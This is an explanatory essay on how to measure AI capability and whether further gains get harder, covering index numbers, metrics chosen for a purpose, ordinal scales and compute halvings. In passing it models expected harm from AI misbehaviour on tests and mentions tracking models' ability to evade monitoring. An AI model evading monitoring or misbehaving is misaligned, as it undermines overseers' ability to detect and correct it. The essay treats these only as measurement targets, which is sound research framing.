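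Money is also an ambiguous scale when prices fall quickly, because measured growth depends on which year's prices are used. Suppose a firm buys ten routine analyses at $13 each and one difficult design at $100. A year later it buys 200 analyses at $1 each and two designs, still at $100 each. Its spending rises from $230 to $400. The amount of AI work it buys has grown 12-fold at the old prices but only 3.6-fold at the new ones. Economists have studied this index-number problem for more than a century and have several reasonable compromises, but no uniquely correct answer.

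Revenue per unit of compute is the most relevant figure for an investor deciding whether to pay for a larger training run. But it is a poor measure of recalcitrance, because a price war could halve it without making the next improvement any harder to find.

### Measures chosen for a purpose

Fogelson and colleagues ask analysts to choose metrics by how much people value each gain, and to treat that choice as a substantive decision. For example, someone who only wants a chess program that beats people has no use for further progress, because a cheap smartphone can already defeat the world champion. If a government gives a contract to whichever model does best, only the models' ranking matters, so a tiny lead is worth as much as a large one.

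Their example of misaligned behaviour shows that the choice can reverse a trend. Expected harm is

$$H = \varepsilon r^t$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of tests on which a model misbehaves and $r$ is the factor by which the harm from one incident grows each year. Suppose that the misbehaviour rate halves every year while the harm per incident triples. After three years the rate has fallen to an eighth, but each incident does 27 times as much harm, so expected harm has risen about 3.4-fold. A company that tracks only the rate would report steady improvement.

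Research output is the relevant measure for forecasting a software intelligence explosion. Forecasters need to compare how much research AI adds with how much research each further gain in efficiency takes, and the arbitrary unit of technology cancels in that comparison. If hardware can grow as well, revenue also matters. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue "singularly important" because companies can keep expanding compute exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost.

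Developers have begun to think this way. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. According to oaoage, Anthropic proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica also plans to track AI's share of the work of developing new models.

Choosing a purpose settles what to measure, but not how to measure it. The research output of a whole company is much harder to measure than a model's loss. Analysts might also look at all the curves first and then choose the purpose that favours the one they like. Stating the purpose in advance would make this harder.

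### Order without size

Capability may not be a single quantity. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that it has no canonical dimension, because nobody can say in general whether a system with excellent logic and a bad memory is more capable than one with poor logic and an excellent memory.

Lewis's essay goes further with a puzzle it attributes to Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement. Suppose every question perfectly separated the models above its difficulty from those below it. A model that passed the ten easiest questions would be better than one that passed nine, but the results would not show how much better. An index gets its distances from questions that models only sometimes answer correctly, so it would lose those distances if the questions separated models perfectly. It seems odd that better measurement should make a real quantity disappear. Lewis is not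 sure that the puzzle is decisive, because a success rate contains more information than a single pass or fail.

But a ranking of models probably captures too little about capability. Lewis points out that people can compare the sizes of some gaps without having a unit. For example, the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States. Similar judgments about AI models count against measuring capability in minutes of time horizon, and they rule out absurd scales, such as Epoch AI's index raised to the 250th power. But we cannot use them to tell whether this year's 15-point gain was the same size as last year's or a fifth larger, and claims about diminishing returns often depend on differences of that size.

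Lewis therefore recommends asking specific questions where possible. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk can look at insurance premiums, the number of incidents and newly reported software vulnerabilities. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking named milestones and comparing models' outputs side by side. But a milestone must matter in its own right. Forecasters who extrapolate the time horizon to one month have a precise target, but they still have to show that something important happens when models reach it.

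### Are further gains getting harder?

Some versions of this question have the same answer on every capability scale, and others do not.

| Version of the question | Same answer on every scale? |
|---|---|
| Does a named achievement take more or less compute than it did a year ago? | Yes |
| Does each further halving of that compute take more research than the last? | Yes |
| Did the latest named achievement take more research than the one before? | Yes, but it may have been a bigger step |
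| Does each further unit of capability take more compute or research than the last? | No |

Epoch AI addresses the first version when it estimates how much less compute better software needs to reach the same capability. This estimate doesn't require a unit of capability.

The second version is closest to what Bostrom meant by recalcitrance. Suppose researchers keep reducing the compute needed to train a model that can do a fixed set of research tasks. The first halving takes 100 researcher-years, the second 150 and the third 225. Each halving takes 50% more researcher time than the last, and no rescaling of capability can change this because the capability stays fixed.

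Counting progress in halvings of compute is also a choice. The three halvings save 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the original compute, so the difficulty would seem to rise much faster if progress were measured in operations saved. The purpose of a study can determine which measure to use. In a study of the feedback loop, each halving matters equally if it lets the same chips support twice as much research.

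Gains that get harder can still come faster if AI does the research. In this example, each halving takes 50% more research than the last, so if each one also doubled the supply of research, the next would take only three quarters as long.

The answers may also differ between achievements. The compute needed for school mathematics could keep halving easily while the compute needed for original research barely fell. For something that no model has yet done, there are no past halvings to count. A forecaster can still estimate the compute it will take without using a capability scale. But to base that estimate on the compute that earlier achievements took, the forecaster has to judge how much bigger the next step is, which requires a measure of size.
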